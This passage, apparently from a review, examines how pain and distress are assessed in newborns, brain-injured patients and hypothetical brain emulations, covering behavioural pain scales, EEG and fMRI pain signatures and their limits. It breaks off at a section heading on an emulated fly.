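Some of the same researchers later tried to set a cut-off using brain scans instead of touch. In *Nociception Coma Scale Revised allows to identify patients with preserved neural basis*, they used positron emission tomography (PET), which can show how much sugar each part of the brain consumes. They selected 13 vegetative patients with very low consumption across the cortex and assumed they could not consciously feel pain. None of these patients had scored above 4, so the team set the cut-off at 5.

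This cut-off gave few false alarms but missed many cases. Of 65 minimally conscious patients whose nails the researchers pressed, only 15 (23%) scored 5 or more. The cut-off also depends on the assumption that feeling pain requires the cortex. If deeper brain structures can produce feelings, as Panksepp argued, some of the 13 patients might have felt the pressure, and a score of 4 or less would be no evidence against pain. In their 2023 review, Bonin and colleagues warn that patients scoring below 5 may still be suffering and need treatment.

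### Scales for intensive care and dementia

Patients on a ventilator have a tube in their throat and cannot cry out. The Behavioral Pain Scale (BPS) therefore scores facial expression, arm movements and how well the patient tolerates the ventilator, since coughing or fighting it may be a sign of pain. The Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT) adds muscle tension, and for patients without a tube it replaces the ventilator item with vocal sounds.

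*Psychometric Properties of Pain Scales in Inpatient Settings* (D'Agostino, Giannetta and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent broad review of such scales. It reports a sensitivity of 74.3% and a specificity of 76.8% for the CPOT, based on 25 studies of 3,220 intensive care patients. At those rates, a nurse using the CPOT would miss about 26 of every 100 patients who were in pain and wrongly flag about 23 of every 100 who were not. These figures are uncertain because the studies had a high risk of bias in how they chose patients.

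PAINAD, a scale for people with dementia, includes laboured breathing and whether a carer can comfort the person. Both signs are useful when someone has been in pain for hours, with no single event, like a heel prick, to time a reaction against. Doloplus-2, another scale for older people, includes changes in social behaviour.

### Checking a scale when nobody can report pain

Researchers can compare a pain scale with the reports of adults who can speak, but they have to use indirect checks for newborns and unresponsive patients.

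Different observers often give the same score on infant pain scales. *Laser Acupuncture at Large Intestine 4 Compared with Oral Glucose Administration* cites agreement statistics of 0.93 to 0.96 for the original PIPP, where 1 is perfect agreement. D'Agostino and colleagues found sufficient agreement on the FLACC in 14 studies and poor agreement in three.

The evidence for the NCS-R is weaker. D'Agostino and colleagues rate its agreement between observers as insufficient, based on research up to 2015. In *Nociception Coma Scale—Revised with Personalized Painful Stimulus Versus Standard Stimulation* (2024), Formisano, Aloisi and colleagues studied 61 patients at seven European centres and found that two observers' scores were correlated and did not differ significantly. But the mean difference between observers ranged from 0 to 2 points, and a 2-point difference could easily move a patient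 across a cut-off.

As with the CRS-R, high agreement shows only that observers see the same behaviour, not whether the patient was in pain.

Another check is whether harmful touch produces higher scores than harmless touch. The NCS-R passed this check in Chatelle's study, and the PIPP has separated painful from painless events in newborns. *Pain assessment during physiotherapy and noxious stimuli* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the NCS-R scores of 93 patients differed between rest, physiotherapy and a deliberately painful stimulus.

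Observers' expectations can inflate such differences, because someone who has just seen a needle go in may look harder for a grimace. *Early life inflammation is associated with spinal cord excitability and nociceptive sensitivity* dealt with this by filming babies' faces and using a flash of light to mark the moment of contact. The people who scored the films did not know whether the baby had received a heel prick or a harmless touch.

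The choice of stimulus also affects the score. Many of Formisano's patients scored 0 when someone pressed on a nail. A patient with no feeling in that hand might not react to the pressure but might react when a physiotherapist moved a stiff arm. The team therefore asked relatives and staff what seemed to hurt each patient, and used that instead. For many patients it was opening a clenched hand, and for one it was pressure on a bedsore. Scores were typically 1 to 1.5 points higher than with nail pressure. The design explains part of that gain, because the team chose whichever stimulus had consistently produced the highest score. The zeros are still good evidence that a standard stimulus misses some patients who can react.

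Passing this check shows that a scale detects the body's response to harm. The check cannot separate felt pain from nociception, because a needle or a hard squeeze can cause both. The painful stimulus also tends to be stronger and more startling than the harmless one, so some of the difference in scores may not be due to harm.

If a scale measures pain, scores should also fall after pain relief. In a small study described in the editorial *Pain in infants*, 13 premature infants received fentanyl through the nose on a total of 22 occasions, and their average PIPP score fell from 5.4 to 4.2. Both averages are in the lowest band, and the editorial mentions no untreated group for comparison. *Fentanyl Exposure Is Associated with Adverse Respiratory Outcomes in Ventilated Preterm Neonates* describes the only multicentre randomised trial of continuous fentanyl in premature babies on ventilators.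 The drug lowered their scores during painful procedures over the first three days, but not their scores for the prolonged pain of being on a ventilator.

That result could mean that fentanyl does not relieve prolonged pain, that the babies had little of it, or that the scale could not detect it. Without self-report, researchers cannot easily tell these apart. D'Agostino and colleagues found 12 studies with poor results and eight with sufficient ones on whether FLACC scores change when pain should have changed. For disorders of consciousness, *Evaluation of the effect of analgesic treatment*, a randomised trial of pain relief, calls for better tools that are sensitive to the dose.

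Even when a pain score falls, the patient may not be in less pain. Opioids make people drowsy, and drowsy patients move and grimace less. A trial of sugar solution in newborns, which measured brain activity as well as behaviour, raised a similar doubt.

Researchers also often compare a new scale with older ones. Chatelle and colleagues cite correlations between the original Nociception Coma Scale and scales for newborns and people with dementia. These correlations are reassuring only if the older scales measure felt pain, which nobody has been able to confirm in newborns either.

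D'Agostino and colleagues examined 41 pain scales and concluded that 36 needed more research. They recommended three, of which only the Paediatric Pain Profile, for children with severe neurological conditions, relies entirely on observation.

### Low scores despite pain

All of these scales depend largely on muscles, so they fail when patients cannot move. Anand's paralysed babies would have scored zero for every facial expression. So would the volunteers described above who stayed awake under muscle relaxants, even if someone had hurt them. Chatelle's team excluded patients who had received relaxants or sedatives in the previous 24 hours and those with limp, paralysed arms, so the scale's published accuracy does not apply to such patients. An emulation running without a simulated body would show none of the behaviours on these scales, whatever it felt.

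In patients with severe spasticity or a breathing tube, facial expression may be the only part of the NCS-R that a doctor can rely on, according to Bonin and colleagues' review. But facial expression is worth at most 3 points, so a patient who could score only there would never reach a cut-off of 4 or 5, however severe the pain. Spasticity affects between 59% and 96% of patients with disorders of consciousness, depending on the study, and can itself be painful.

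A tube in the windpipe interferes less with pain scoring. *Can the NCS-R be used in patients with a tracheostomy?* found that the scale still worked in these patients, but those whose tube prevented speech scored lower for voice. It recommends recording the presence of the tube alongside the score.

People with locked-in syndrome provide some of the clearest evidence that pain can continue with very little behaviour. Many of them can answer questions by blinking. Bonin and colleagues describe a 2022 survey in which half the respondents were in pain, and 52% of those did not tell the staff. Researchers could test the pain scales against these patients' reports, though only for people whose brains process pain fairly normally.

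Sedation makes a score harder to interpret, because it can reduce both pain and the signs of pain. The COMFORT scale, for children in intensive care, combines pain, distress and sedation in one total. D'Agostino and colleagues describe a low total as showing adequate sedation or pain control. A comfortable child and a child too heavily sedated to react could therefore get the same score, even if the second child were still in some pain.

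Exhaustion can also suppress a baby's reaction to pain. A baby who cries at the first needle may be too tired to cry at the fifth, and a sick baby may lie still for days despite being in pain. The PIPP-R's extra points compensate for weak reactions, but a baby who does not react at all gets none.

Adding physical measurements helps somewhat. *Evaluation of Pain in the Pediatric Patient Admitted to Sub-Intensive Care*, a review of children's scales, describes a comparison in which scales that included such measurements did better than those based on behaviour alone. Bonin and colleagues describe a new scale for brain-injured patients that includes breathing rate, skin temperature and tears. Its scores change with physiotherapy and pain relief. But several of them can also change with fever, infection and drugs. Like the hormones in Anand's work, these measurements show that the body is responding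 to something, but not necessarily that the patient feels it.

### High scores without pain

A hungry baby may cry steadily, kick, squirm and screw up its face. This could easily score 7 out of 10 on the FLACC pain scale, and a baby with a broken leg could get the same score. A nurse would probably try feeding the baby. If the crying then stopped, hunger would be the likelier explanation, so the response to care can be more informative than the score.

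Fear can raise the score in the same way. A high score in a frightened child who is not in pain is a false positive for pain but a true positive for distress. This mistake is much less serious when the aim is to detect suffering than when a doctor is choosing a painkiller. Bonin and colleagues note that groaning and grimacing in brain-injured patients can also come from agitation, which may or may not feel bad.

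Reflexes are the most difficult case, because they could produce a high score without any experience. Many clinicians regard grimacing and crying in vegetative patients as reflexes, but Chatelle and colleagues group grimacing with the more complex behaviours typical of minimally conscious patients. The scale gives grimacing 2 points, twice as many as it gives a reflex movement of the mouth. A patient who pulled a hand away (2), grimaced (2) and groaned (1) would reach even the strict cut-off of 5, yet each of those responses could be a reflex on at least one of these views.

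The higher-scoring movements do not solve this problem. Reaching towards the painful place earns 3 points on the pain scale, but the same movement on the CRS-R is enough to change a patient's diagnosis from vegetative to minimally conscious. Part of the difference in pain scores between the two groups therefore comes from how doctors define the groups, and that part is not independent evidence that the pain scale measures conscious pain.

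Hawkins reports that many authors see giving pain relief to patients with disorders of consciousness, without waiting for proof, as a moral duty. The main drawback is that the drugs can reduce alertness and interfere with rehabilitation. They can also make the patient's behaviour harder to interpret, since a patient who becomes quiet after a dose may be more comfortable or only more sedated.

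## Reading pain and distress from brain activity

Because pain scales depend heavily on muscles, researchers have also looked for signs of pain in the brain. Two of the best-tested signs are a short EEG wave in newborns and an fMRI pattern in adults. Both distinguish harmful stimuli from harmless ones fairly well, but it is much less clear that either detects pain in people who cannot say whether they feel any.

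### How researchers make a brain marker

The method is similar in both cases.

1. Record brain activity while people receive harmful and harmless stimuli.
2. Give each part of the recording a weight, so that the weighted total is high for harmful stimuli and low for harmless ones.
3. Keep the weights fixed and apply them to new people.
4. Check that other strong experiences, such as a loud noise or an upsetting picture, do not also produce a high total, and that painkillers lower it.

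Adults can rate how much each stimulus hurt, so researchers can weight brain activity to predict those ratings. Because newborns can't give ratings, researchers can only fit the pattern of brain activity to what they did to the baby. The newborn marker therefore measures a response to harm, and showing that it measures pain requires a further argument.

### The newborn template

*Nociceptive brain activity as a measure of analgesic efficacy in infants* (Hartley, Duff and colleagues, 2017) introduced the newborn marker. According to Scientific American's *Is the Baby in Pain?*, the team first recorded EEG from 18 healthy full-term babies during a heel prick, a mildly painful poke on the foot, flashes of light, tones and gentle touches. Only the prick and the poke produced a large wave at the top of the head, about half a second later.

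Recordings from 14 other babies, together with heart rate data, suggested that general arousal did not explain the wave. The wave could appear in babies who did not grimace, and the team did not detect it in 12 babies after numbing their feet.

The typical shape of this wave became a template. *Behavioural discrimination of noxious stimuli in infants is dependent on brain maturation* describes how to score a new recording. Software shifts the recording by up to 50 milliseconds to find the best match, then scales the template to fit the EEG between 400 and 700 milliseconds after the stimulus. In its simplest form, the scaling is a regression:

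magnitude = sum of (template × recording) ÷ sum of (template²)

Suppose the template has the values 2, 4 and 2 at three moments, and the recording has 3, 5 and 1. The magnitude is (6 + 20 + 2) ÷ (4 + 16 + 4), or about 1.2. Researchers set the scale so that full-term newborns average 1.0 after a heel prick.

The same study scored recordings in which someone held the baby's foot but did nothing else. It used the 80th percentile of those scores, a magnitude of 0.34, as the cut-off for deciding whether an individual baby had responded. About one recording in five would therefore count as a response with no stimulus, a false-positive rate close to the highest among the command-following analyses. False positives matter less when researchers compare averages between groups of babies, which is the measure's intended use. Rebeccah Slater, who led the Oxford team, told Scientific American that they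 had not developed the measure to assess pain in individual infants.

#### Tests at other hospitals

Aspbury, Mansfield and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing a standardised approach for the measurement of neonatal noxious-evoked brain activity*, tested the template on babies from two other English hospitals after publishing their predictions. In 60 babies at University College London Hospital, the response to a real heel prick scored 0.88 higher on average than the response to a sham one. In 31 babies in Exeter, the difference was smaller, at 0.31, but still statistically significant.

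The team had also predicted that the average response to a real prick would be within 0.2 of the standard value of 1.0. The London average, 1.33, was outside that range. The Exeter average, 0.92, was inside it, but the estimate was too imprecise to meet the prediction. Differences in equipment may be responsible. The template can separate a prick from a sham at a new hospital, but scores from different hospitals may not be comparable.

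Machine learning has not yet produced a reliable test for individual babies. In *Machine learning classification of EEG responses to pain-related vs non-pain-related stimulus*, Hamwi, Du and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of classifier to distinguish brain activity in the second before a heel prick from activity in the second after it in 72 premature babies. Average accuracy ranged from 58% to 82%, depending on the classifier and the babies' age (guessing would give 50%). Even the best result may not reflect pain, because the lancet was only resting on the heel before the prick, so a classifier could succeed by detecting the sudden movement when the blade fired.

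Gunawan, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found 55 studies for their review, *Electroencephalography during acute painful procedures in neonates*, and could analyse EEG details from 44. The median study had recordings from 41 babies, and 40 of the 44 used a heel prick. No pain scale for newborns yet includes a brain measure. The review is the first stage of a project to pool the original recordings. Baxter, van der Vaart and colleagues (2025) set out the project in *Is noxious stimulus-evoked electroencephalography response a reliable, valid, and interpretable outcome measure*. They will compare real pricks with sham ones, and harmful procedures with and without anaesthesia. They have left numbing creams out of the main comparison because early evidence suggests they may not penetrate deeply enough to relieve pain.

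If the pooled results are good, they will show that the wave depends on harmful signals reaching the brain, but they cannot show that the baby feels pain, as Aspbury and colleagues say of their own results. The *Statistical analysis plan for the Petal trial*, which tests whether a parent's touch relieves pain, says that the wave's magnitude does not directly reflect even nociception. Reviewers of *Quantifying noxious-evoked baseline sensitivity in neonates to optimise analgesic trials* objected that nobody had compared the size of a baby's brain response with an independent measure of the baby's sensitivity to pain. In one of that paper's experiments, gentle touch reduced the brain response but not the reflex that pulls the leg away.

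### The adult signature

In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) studied people who could report what they felt. They applied heat to the forearms of 20 healthy volunteers for ten seconds at a time, at one warm and three painful temperatures, and asked for a rating each time. They then used machine learning to assign a weight to each small cube of the brain image, so that the weighted activity predicted the ratings. When they predicted each volunteer's ratings using only the other volunteers' data, the average error was about one point on a nine-point scale.

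A scan's score is the sum of each cube's activity multiplied by its weight. This invented example has only three cubes.

| | Weight | Activity in scan A | Activity in scan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| Cube 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Cube 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Score | | 1.7 | −0.5 |

Both scans contain the same total activity, but only scan A exceeds the cut-off of 1.40 that the team derived from the first 20 volunteers. The signature can therefore distinguish two experiences that activate the same regions in different patterns.

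The team tested it on new people in two ways. They compared a single score with a cut-off, and they compared the scores from two scans of the same person to see which was higher.

| Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct choice between two scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and warmth, first 20 volunteers | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Pain and warmth, 33 new volunteers | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Pain and warmth, 40 people after a break-up | 85% | 78% | 93% |
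| Pain and a photograph of the former partner, same 40 people | 85% | 73% | 95% |

In the second row, the team recalculated the cut-off because they used a different scanner. In the last two rows, they kept the original cut-off and accuracy fell, though having fewer trials per person may also have contributed. In 27% of people, the brain response to a photograph of a former partner, which caused emotional but not physical pain, exceeded the cut-off.

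Identifying which of two scans shows pain is more accurate than judging a single scan, but it is hard to do for someone who may already be in constant pain, because there may be no scan taken without pain for comparison.

In a fourth experiment, 21 volunteers received remifentanil, a strong opioid. The drug reduced the response by 53% whether or not they knew they were getting it, so expectations do not explain the drop.

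Among painful stimuli, the signature predicted how much a person said the heat hurt, even after Wager and colleagues controlled for its temperature. But it also distinguished strong warmth from mild warmth, neither of which hurt, so it partly measures the strength of any sensation on the skin.

Researchers have since applied the signature in more than 40 independent groups, including people in pain from pressure and electric shocks (Duff, Moultrie and colleagues, 2020, *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures*). *Comparing neural responses to cutaneous heat and pressure pain in healthy participants* (2025) used it, with the same weights, to score both heat and pressure pain. Wager and colleagues warned that the signature might be less accurate in patients than in healthy people, and that it could not rule out pain in someone whose brain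 produces pain in an unusual way. That could easily be true after a severe brain injury.

#### Applying the adult signature to babies

Duff and colleagues applied the adult weights to scans of 37 newborns and ten adults. They pressed blunt-tipped probes against the sole of the foot, using forces that the adults called mildly painful and that do not visibly distress babies. The signature appeared in both groups and grew stronger as the force increased.

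A second adult signature did not appear in the babies. It tracks changes in reported pain that the strength of the stimulus cannot explain, such as those caused by expectation. *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates* (2026) therefore uses both signatures to analyze placebo experiments. Duff and colleagues suggest that newborns register the strength of a harmful stimulus much as adults do but lack the expectations and context that shape adult pain.

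That explanation of the difference is plausible, but it assumes that a brain pattern that accompanies pain in adults also accompanies pain in babies a few days old. The team did not try signatures of negative emotion on the babies because those had shown no response in the adults.

### Sugar before a heel prick

Newborns often get a few drops of sugar solution before a painful procedure. *Improving the treatment of infant pain* cites a review of 74 studies, with more than 7,000 infants, which found that the solution works for short procedures. Those studies mostly measured pain by behaviour and physical signs. In 2010 Slater and colleagues published a trial from University College Hospital in London that also recorded brain activity.

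Researchers randomly assigned 59 newborns to receive half a millilitre of sugar solution or sterile water two minutes before a heel prick that each baby needed anyway. Neither the parents nor the staff knew which liquid each baby had received. The main analysis covered the 44 babies with usable data.

| | Sugar | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain score (PIPP) | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Babies whose facial expression did not change | 7 of 20 | 0 of 24 |
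| Average brain response | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The brain response, measured on an older scale than the template's, did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did the reflex withdrawal of the leg. Slater's team concluded that sugar might not relieve pain and that doctors should not interpret the lower scores as relief.

On this reading, sugar calms the baby's face but the baby still hurts, so a nurse relying on the pain scale would be falsely reassured. *Improving the treatment of infant pain* similarly warns that babies with low behavioural scores may still be in pain, because signals from a harmful stimulus can reach the cortex without any visible reaction.

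The other reading is that the EEG recorded nociception and sugar reduced the pain at a later stage. An electrode on the scalp detects an early response near the surface of the brain, so it could miss a change in deeper structures or in whatever makes the signal unpleasant.

Research on adults makes this second interpretation credible. In *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, volunteers changed how much heat hurt by imagining it as more or less harmful. Their pain ratings changed, but Wager's signature did not. If they had been unable to speak, a researcher relying on the signature would have missed the change in their pain. Facial expression can't reliably settle such disagreements either. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* (2024) found that existing brain signatures of pain could not predict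 how much healthy volunteers grimaced, so facial expressions and the signatures seem to reflect partly different things.

The trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect on the brain. Judging by the published confidence intervals, sugar could have cut the average response by about half without the trial detecting it. The effect on behaviour is less certain in some babies. *Pain Management During Neonatal Blood Sampling*, a 2026 overview, reports an average reduction of 1.7 PIPP points 30 seconds after a heel prick, but little or no effect at that time in babies born at term.

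In a later trial, Slater's group gave premature babies morphine or a placebo before a heel prick and an eye examination. They stopped the trial after 31 babies because morphine was causing breathing problems. Neither the brain response nor the pain scores had differed significantly between the groups. Researchers can conclude little from this, because morphine may not relieve this kind of pain at that age, or the trial may have been too small to detect an effect.

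### Activity in "pain" regions without pain

Pain activates a set of brain regions that includes the thalamus, the somatosensory cortex (which receives signals from the body), the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Neuroscientists have often called this set the pain matrix. Some researchers have argued strongly against the name's implication that activity in these regions indicates pain.

In 2011 André Mouraux, Giandomenico Iannetti and colleagues scanned volunteers who received painful heat, harmless touches, sounds and flashes of light in random order. Most of the pain matrix responded to all four. The response was larger when volunteers found a stimulus more striking, whether or not it hurt. Mouraux and Iannetti concluded that much of this activity reflects salience, meaning how strongly a stimulus stands out and draws attention, as painful ones nearly always do.

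In 2016, Tim Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues reported brain scans of two people born unable to feel pain because of a rare genetic mutation, and of four healthy volunteers. All six received sharp mechanical stimuli. The two pain-free people felt the stimuli but no pain, yet their pain matrix responded much as the volunteers' did.

Two people is a very small sample, but one clear case is enough to refute the claim that activity in these regions always means pain. The mutation blocks signals from the nerve fibres that detect harm, so the activity probably came from touch and the surprise of being poked. A loud alarm might activate the same regions in an unresponsive patient or an emulation.

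The result is weaker evidence against Wager's signature, which depends on the pattern of activity within regions as well as on whether they are active. Wager and colleagues tested this in single regions that both heat and photographs of a former partner activated. The pattern within a region identified the painful scan 78% of the time on average, but could not reliably distinguish photographs of the former partner from those of a friend. The signature also includes areas that respond specifically to the body.

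Photographs are a fairly easy comparison, however, because they don't cause a sudden sensation on the skin, as a burn or a jab does. A harder test would check whether a startling poke exceeds the signature's cut-off in people who cannot feel pain.

The regions may not be necessary for pain either. In 2016 Justin Feinstein and colleagues described a man in whom an infection had destroyed most of the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides of the brain. He still felt pain and found it unpleasant. A scan showing no activity in those regions would therefore be poor evidence that an injured person was comfortable.

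### Pain that does not bother the person

People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, say they feel pain but do not seem to mind it. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six such patients, all with damage that included the insula. The patients could recognize a pinprick as painful and tell sharp from dull. But they did not pull away or grimace, and some smiled or laughed. They also did not react to threatening gestures.

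Some philosophers think pain has separable parts, a sensation and its unpleasantness, and that these patients have only the first. Colin Klein has argued instead that they have lost a general concern for their bodies, which would explain why threats do not bother them either. On both views, someone can feel pain without suffering from it in the ordinary way.

This makes it harder to detect suffering with a pain signature. In healthy people, the intensity and unpleasantness of pain are very closely related. *Distinct Brain Systems* cites correlations above 0.9 and says that the experiments behind Wager's signature did not separate the two. A signature trained on such people could be tracking either, so we can't tell from a high score alone whether a patient with damage to the insula minds the pain.

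Hypnosis offers one way to separate the unpleasantness of pain from its intensity. In 1997 Pierre Rainville and colleagues asked hypnotised volunteers to put a hand in painfully hot water, and used suggestion to make the pain feel either more unpleasant or less. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex changed with the unpleasantness, while activity in the primary somatosensory cortex did not. That makes the anterior cingulate a candidate marker of distress. But it also responds to almost anything striking, and Feinstein's patient still suffered even though most of his was missing.

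### Scans of vegetative and minimally conscious patients

The best-known scans of pain processing after severe brain injury come from the University of Liège. In 2002 Steven Laureys and colleagues studied 15 vegetative patients and 15 healthy volunteers. They stimulated a nerve at the wrist with electric pulses that the volunteers found painful, and used PET to measure blood flow in the brain.

Every patient's midbrain, thalamus and primary somatosensory cortex responded. In the volunteers, but not the patients, the activity also spread to the insula, the anterior cingulate and other areas. The patients' primary somatosensory cortex seemed to be cut off from these areas. Laureys and colleagues took this as a sign that the patients were probably not consciously feeling pain, since many theories hold that an isolated response in one sensory area is not enough for awareness.

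In 2008, Mélanie Boly, Laureys and others used the same kind of stimulation on five minimally conscious patients. The patients' brain responses were about as widespread as the volunteers' and included the insula and anterior cingulate. Boly and colleagues concluded that such patients probably can feel pain and need treatment for it.

The contrast between the two groups is fairly good evidence that harmful signals travel further in minimally conscious brains. It is weaker evidence about pain. A strong electric pulse also attracts attention, and the scans compared it with rest, so widespread activity might mean only that the patient noticed the pulse. Still, if a patient shows other signs of awareness, it would be odd to assume that they noticed the pulse but felt no pain.

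The negative result in vegetative patients is less secure. In 2003 Jan Kassubek and colleagues stimulated seven patients in a long-term vegetative state caused by lack of oxygen, and found activity in the cingulate cortex and near the insula. In 2013 Alexandra Markl and colleagues used fMRI on 30 vegetative patients and found activity in some part of the pain matrix in about half of them. Averaging results across a group can hide patients whose brains respond more widely. Some patients may also have been misdiagnosed.

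#### The 1994 task force

In 1994 an American task force denied that vegetative patients can feel pain, with far more confidence than these scans would justify. It cited the patients' behaviour, brain damage found at autopsy, and scans showing that the cortex used about as little energy as under deep anaesthesia.

The task force argued mainly that vegetative patients cannot be in pain, because pain is a conscious experience and these patients are by definition unconscious. The argument is valid, but it applies only to patients who really are unconscious, and a doctor at the bedside cannot be sure which ones are. In Bodien's study, about one in five patients in a coma or vegetative state followed commands in a scanner or on EEG. If those patients were never truly vegetative, as a defender of the task force could reply, the definition still holds, but a doctor cannot use it to decide whether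 a particular patient is in pain.

Hawkins's broader objection, which draws on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, is that consciousness may not be all or nothing. Someone might lose language, memory and planning but keep some capacity for pain or emotion. If so, a diagnosis with only two possible answers is a poor basis for declaring a whole group unable to suffer.

The claim that pain needs a cortex is also open to dispute. In 1999 Alan Shewmon and colleagues described four children born with little or no cerebral cortex who nevertheless seemed to recognise familiar people and respond to music. Their brains had developed that way before birth and may have adapted in ways an injured adult's brain could not. But if the children were aware, scans of the cortex alone could miss suffering.

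### Distress that is not pain

No form of distress has a validated marker in people who cannot report what they feel. Pain comes close, but only in that newborn EEG reliably shows a response to a harmful procedure.

*Brain Signature Predicts Negative Emotion in Individuals* (Weaver, 2015) describes an fMRI signature that Luke Chang, Wager and colleagues trained on reactions to distressing photographs. In 61 new volunteers who could report their feelings, it separated strong from weak negative emotion with about 93% accuracy, and it did not respond to painful heat. This suggests that physical pain and emotional distress need different markers, so a scan showing no pain would not rule out emotional distress. The signature has not been validated in patients who cannot communicate, many of whom could not look at a photograph.

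Fear can cause a racing heart and sweating, but so can fever and exertion. Researchers have trained an fMRI signature of fear on volunteers' ratings of frightening pictures. Looking only at the amygdala, the region most often associated with fear, would not work. In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues asked three people without a working amygdala on either side to breathe air rich in carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation, and all three panicked.

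Doctors can sometimes recognise delirium, a state of severe confusion common in hospital patients, because it usually slows the brain's rhythms on EEG. But many brain injuries also slow these rhythms, and doctors can't tell from the slowing whether the patient is distressed. In 2002 William Breitbart and colleagues interviewed cancer patients who had recovered from delirium. About half remembered it, and most of those had found it very distressing. Patients who had been quiet and withdrawn were as distressed as those who had been agitated, though an observer would probably have worried more about the agitated ones.

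Isolation is even harder to measure. The closest marker is a signature of social rejection, trained on the brain activity of people looking at photographs of former partners. Like the pain markers, it relies on comparing brain activity at one moment with activity at another. Loneliness can last for months without a clear beginning, so researchers have no baseline for comparison. Constant fear or pain would present the same problem.

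Hawkins is most concerned about existential distress, such as anguish over one's situation or the loss of any purpose. Such distress probably requires more intact thinking than fear does, and it is difficult to know how many unresponsive patients are capable of it. A patient who can imagine playing tennis on request might well be.

No brain marker of existential distress exists, even for people who can describe it. Hawkins proposes using the technology behind command-following tests to let patients express social and emotional needs, even when it is too unreliable for medical decisions. For the few patients who can answer, asking about fear or loneliness would reveal more than any current scan. For everyone else, Hawkins recommends comfortable surroundings, music and the voices of people they love, which may help even if no one can measure their distress.

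## Which of these tests could be run on an emulation

An emulation has no scalp, blood or face, so nearly every test used on patients would need a simulated substitute for some part of the body. Builders could supply most of these, but it is less certain that a positive result would mean the same in software as in a patient.

### What each test needs

| Test | What it needs | Could an emulation supply it? |
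|---|---|---|
| Following commands | Hearing, language, memory and sustained effort | Only if the circuits for all of these work and builders add simulated hearing |
| Broken patterns of tones | Hearing, attention and EEG | Yes, with simulated hearing and EEG |
| Surprise at words in a story | Hearing, language and EEG | Only in a human emulation, with simulated hearing and EEG |
| Perturbational complexity index (PCI) | A pulse and a recording of the response | Yes, but the human cut-off may not apply |
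| EEG slowing and anaesthesia monitors | Electrical fields at the scalp | Yes, if the model has enough detail to calculate them |
| Pain scales | A face, voice and limbs, and sometimes heart rate and breathing | Only with a simulated body that the brain model controls |
| Newborn pain template | A harmful stimulus, EEG and a newborn's brain | Only in an emulation of a newborn |
| Adult pain signature | Changes in blood oxygen across the brain | Yes, with an added model of blood flow |

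To simulate hearing, builders have to convert a recorded voice into firing in the model's auditory nerve and decide how strongly each sound drives each neuron. If they get this wrong, the emulation could be effectively deaf, and its failure to follow a command would not be evidence that it was unaware. Builders could first check that sounds produce the same responses in the emulation's hearing areas as they did in the original brain.

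An emulation would need more than an animated face to be tested with pain scales. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a 2026 map of the fly's whole nervous system, in which local circuits share control of behaviour. Maps of the brain alone leave out its interaction with the body. An emulation of a human brain scanned without its spinal cord might still grimace, because the neurons that move the face are in the brainstem, but it could not pull a hand away by reflex.

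The EEG signal comes mainly from currents flowing along many aligned neurons in the cortex. Calculating it requires the neurons' shapes and positions, but many large models treat each neuron as a single point. A weighted sum of synaptic currents can partly make up for this. In 2015 Alberto Mazzoni and colleagues found that such a sum, taken from a network of point neurons, closely approximated the electrical field that realistically shaped neurons would produce. A calculated EEG would also be free of the muscle activity that caused so much trouble in Cruse's patients.

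The pulse is the easiest part of PCI to supply, because builders can inject current into any group of model neurons. They could run the emulation twice from the same saved state, with and without the pulse, so that every difference between the runs came from the pulse. But comparing the runs this way would change what the index measures. In some networks, a single extra spike eventually alters activity everywhere, unpredictably. The differences would then look almost random, compress badly and produce a very high score, whether or not the emulation was aware. Averaging over many starting states, as researchers do with patients, would remove most of this effect. Builders would also need a new cut-off, because the human one depends on the electrodes and the noise in real recordings. They have no emulations known to be conscious or unconscious to calibrate it against.

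### What full access adds

An emulation's builders can record every modelled neuron at every moment, whereas an EEG electrode picks up the blurred activity of a great many cells through the skull. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, treat this access as a threat to privacy because outsiders might be able to use it to extract a person's memories and experiences.

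Being able to restart from a saved state would greatly improve command-following tests. Researchers could play "keep opening and closing your hand" in one run, then restart from the same state and play a similar sentence that asks for nothing. As long as the software used the same random numbers both times, any difference between the runs would come from the words. Researchers could also measure the false-positive rate by analysing the emulation's own runs without a command, instead of relying on recordings from other people. They could repeat the test from hundreds of saved moments, in case the emulation was asleep or distracted during some of them. As with patients, more attempts would mean more chances of a false positive, and each rerun would repeat any distress.

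Builders can also stimulate or silence any part of the model. Minnick and colleagues used this to trace the overactive smell circuit in their model fly, silencing 11 types of neuron one at a time. Silencing one type reduced the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 50%, and silencing any of the other ten made almost no difference. Silencing all 11 together reduced the share to 3%, far below the 40% predicted by adding up the separate effects. A researcher who looked for the cause of a distress marker by testing one part at a time could therefore wrongly dismiss parts that matter only in combination.

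Finally, builders can add an output channel. If an emulation of a paralysed person still produced the right signals in the neurons that control speech, software could turn those signals into a voice. This would not help if the fault lay in language or memory. Software trained to produce fluent sentences might also produce them from almost any input, so builders would need to base the translation from signals to speech on what those neurons do in living people.

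Researchers can read an emulation's activity without knowing what it means. Linssen and Koene point out that there is not yet a general way to decode spikes. Minnick and colleagues could interpret some of their model's output neurons as favouring approach to a smell and others as favouring avoidance, but only because earlier experiments on living flies had shown what those neurons do. Even then, the interpretation covers only what the fly will do, not whether anything feels bad to it.

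For a human emulation, the original person could help researchers link brain activity to pain. Before the scan, the person could rate painful heat while researchers recorded their brain activity, then used the data to train a pain signature for that brain. This signature would probably suit the emulation better than one trained on strangers. It would still rest on a living person's reports, and using it would require assuming that the same activity feels the same in software.

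### The Eon fly

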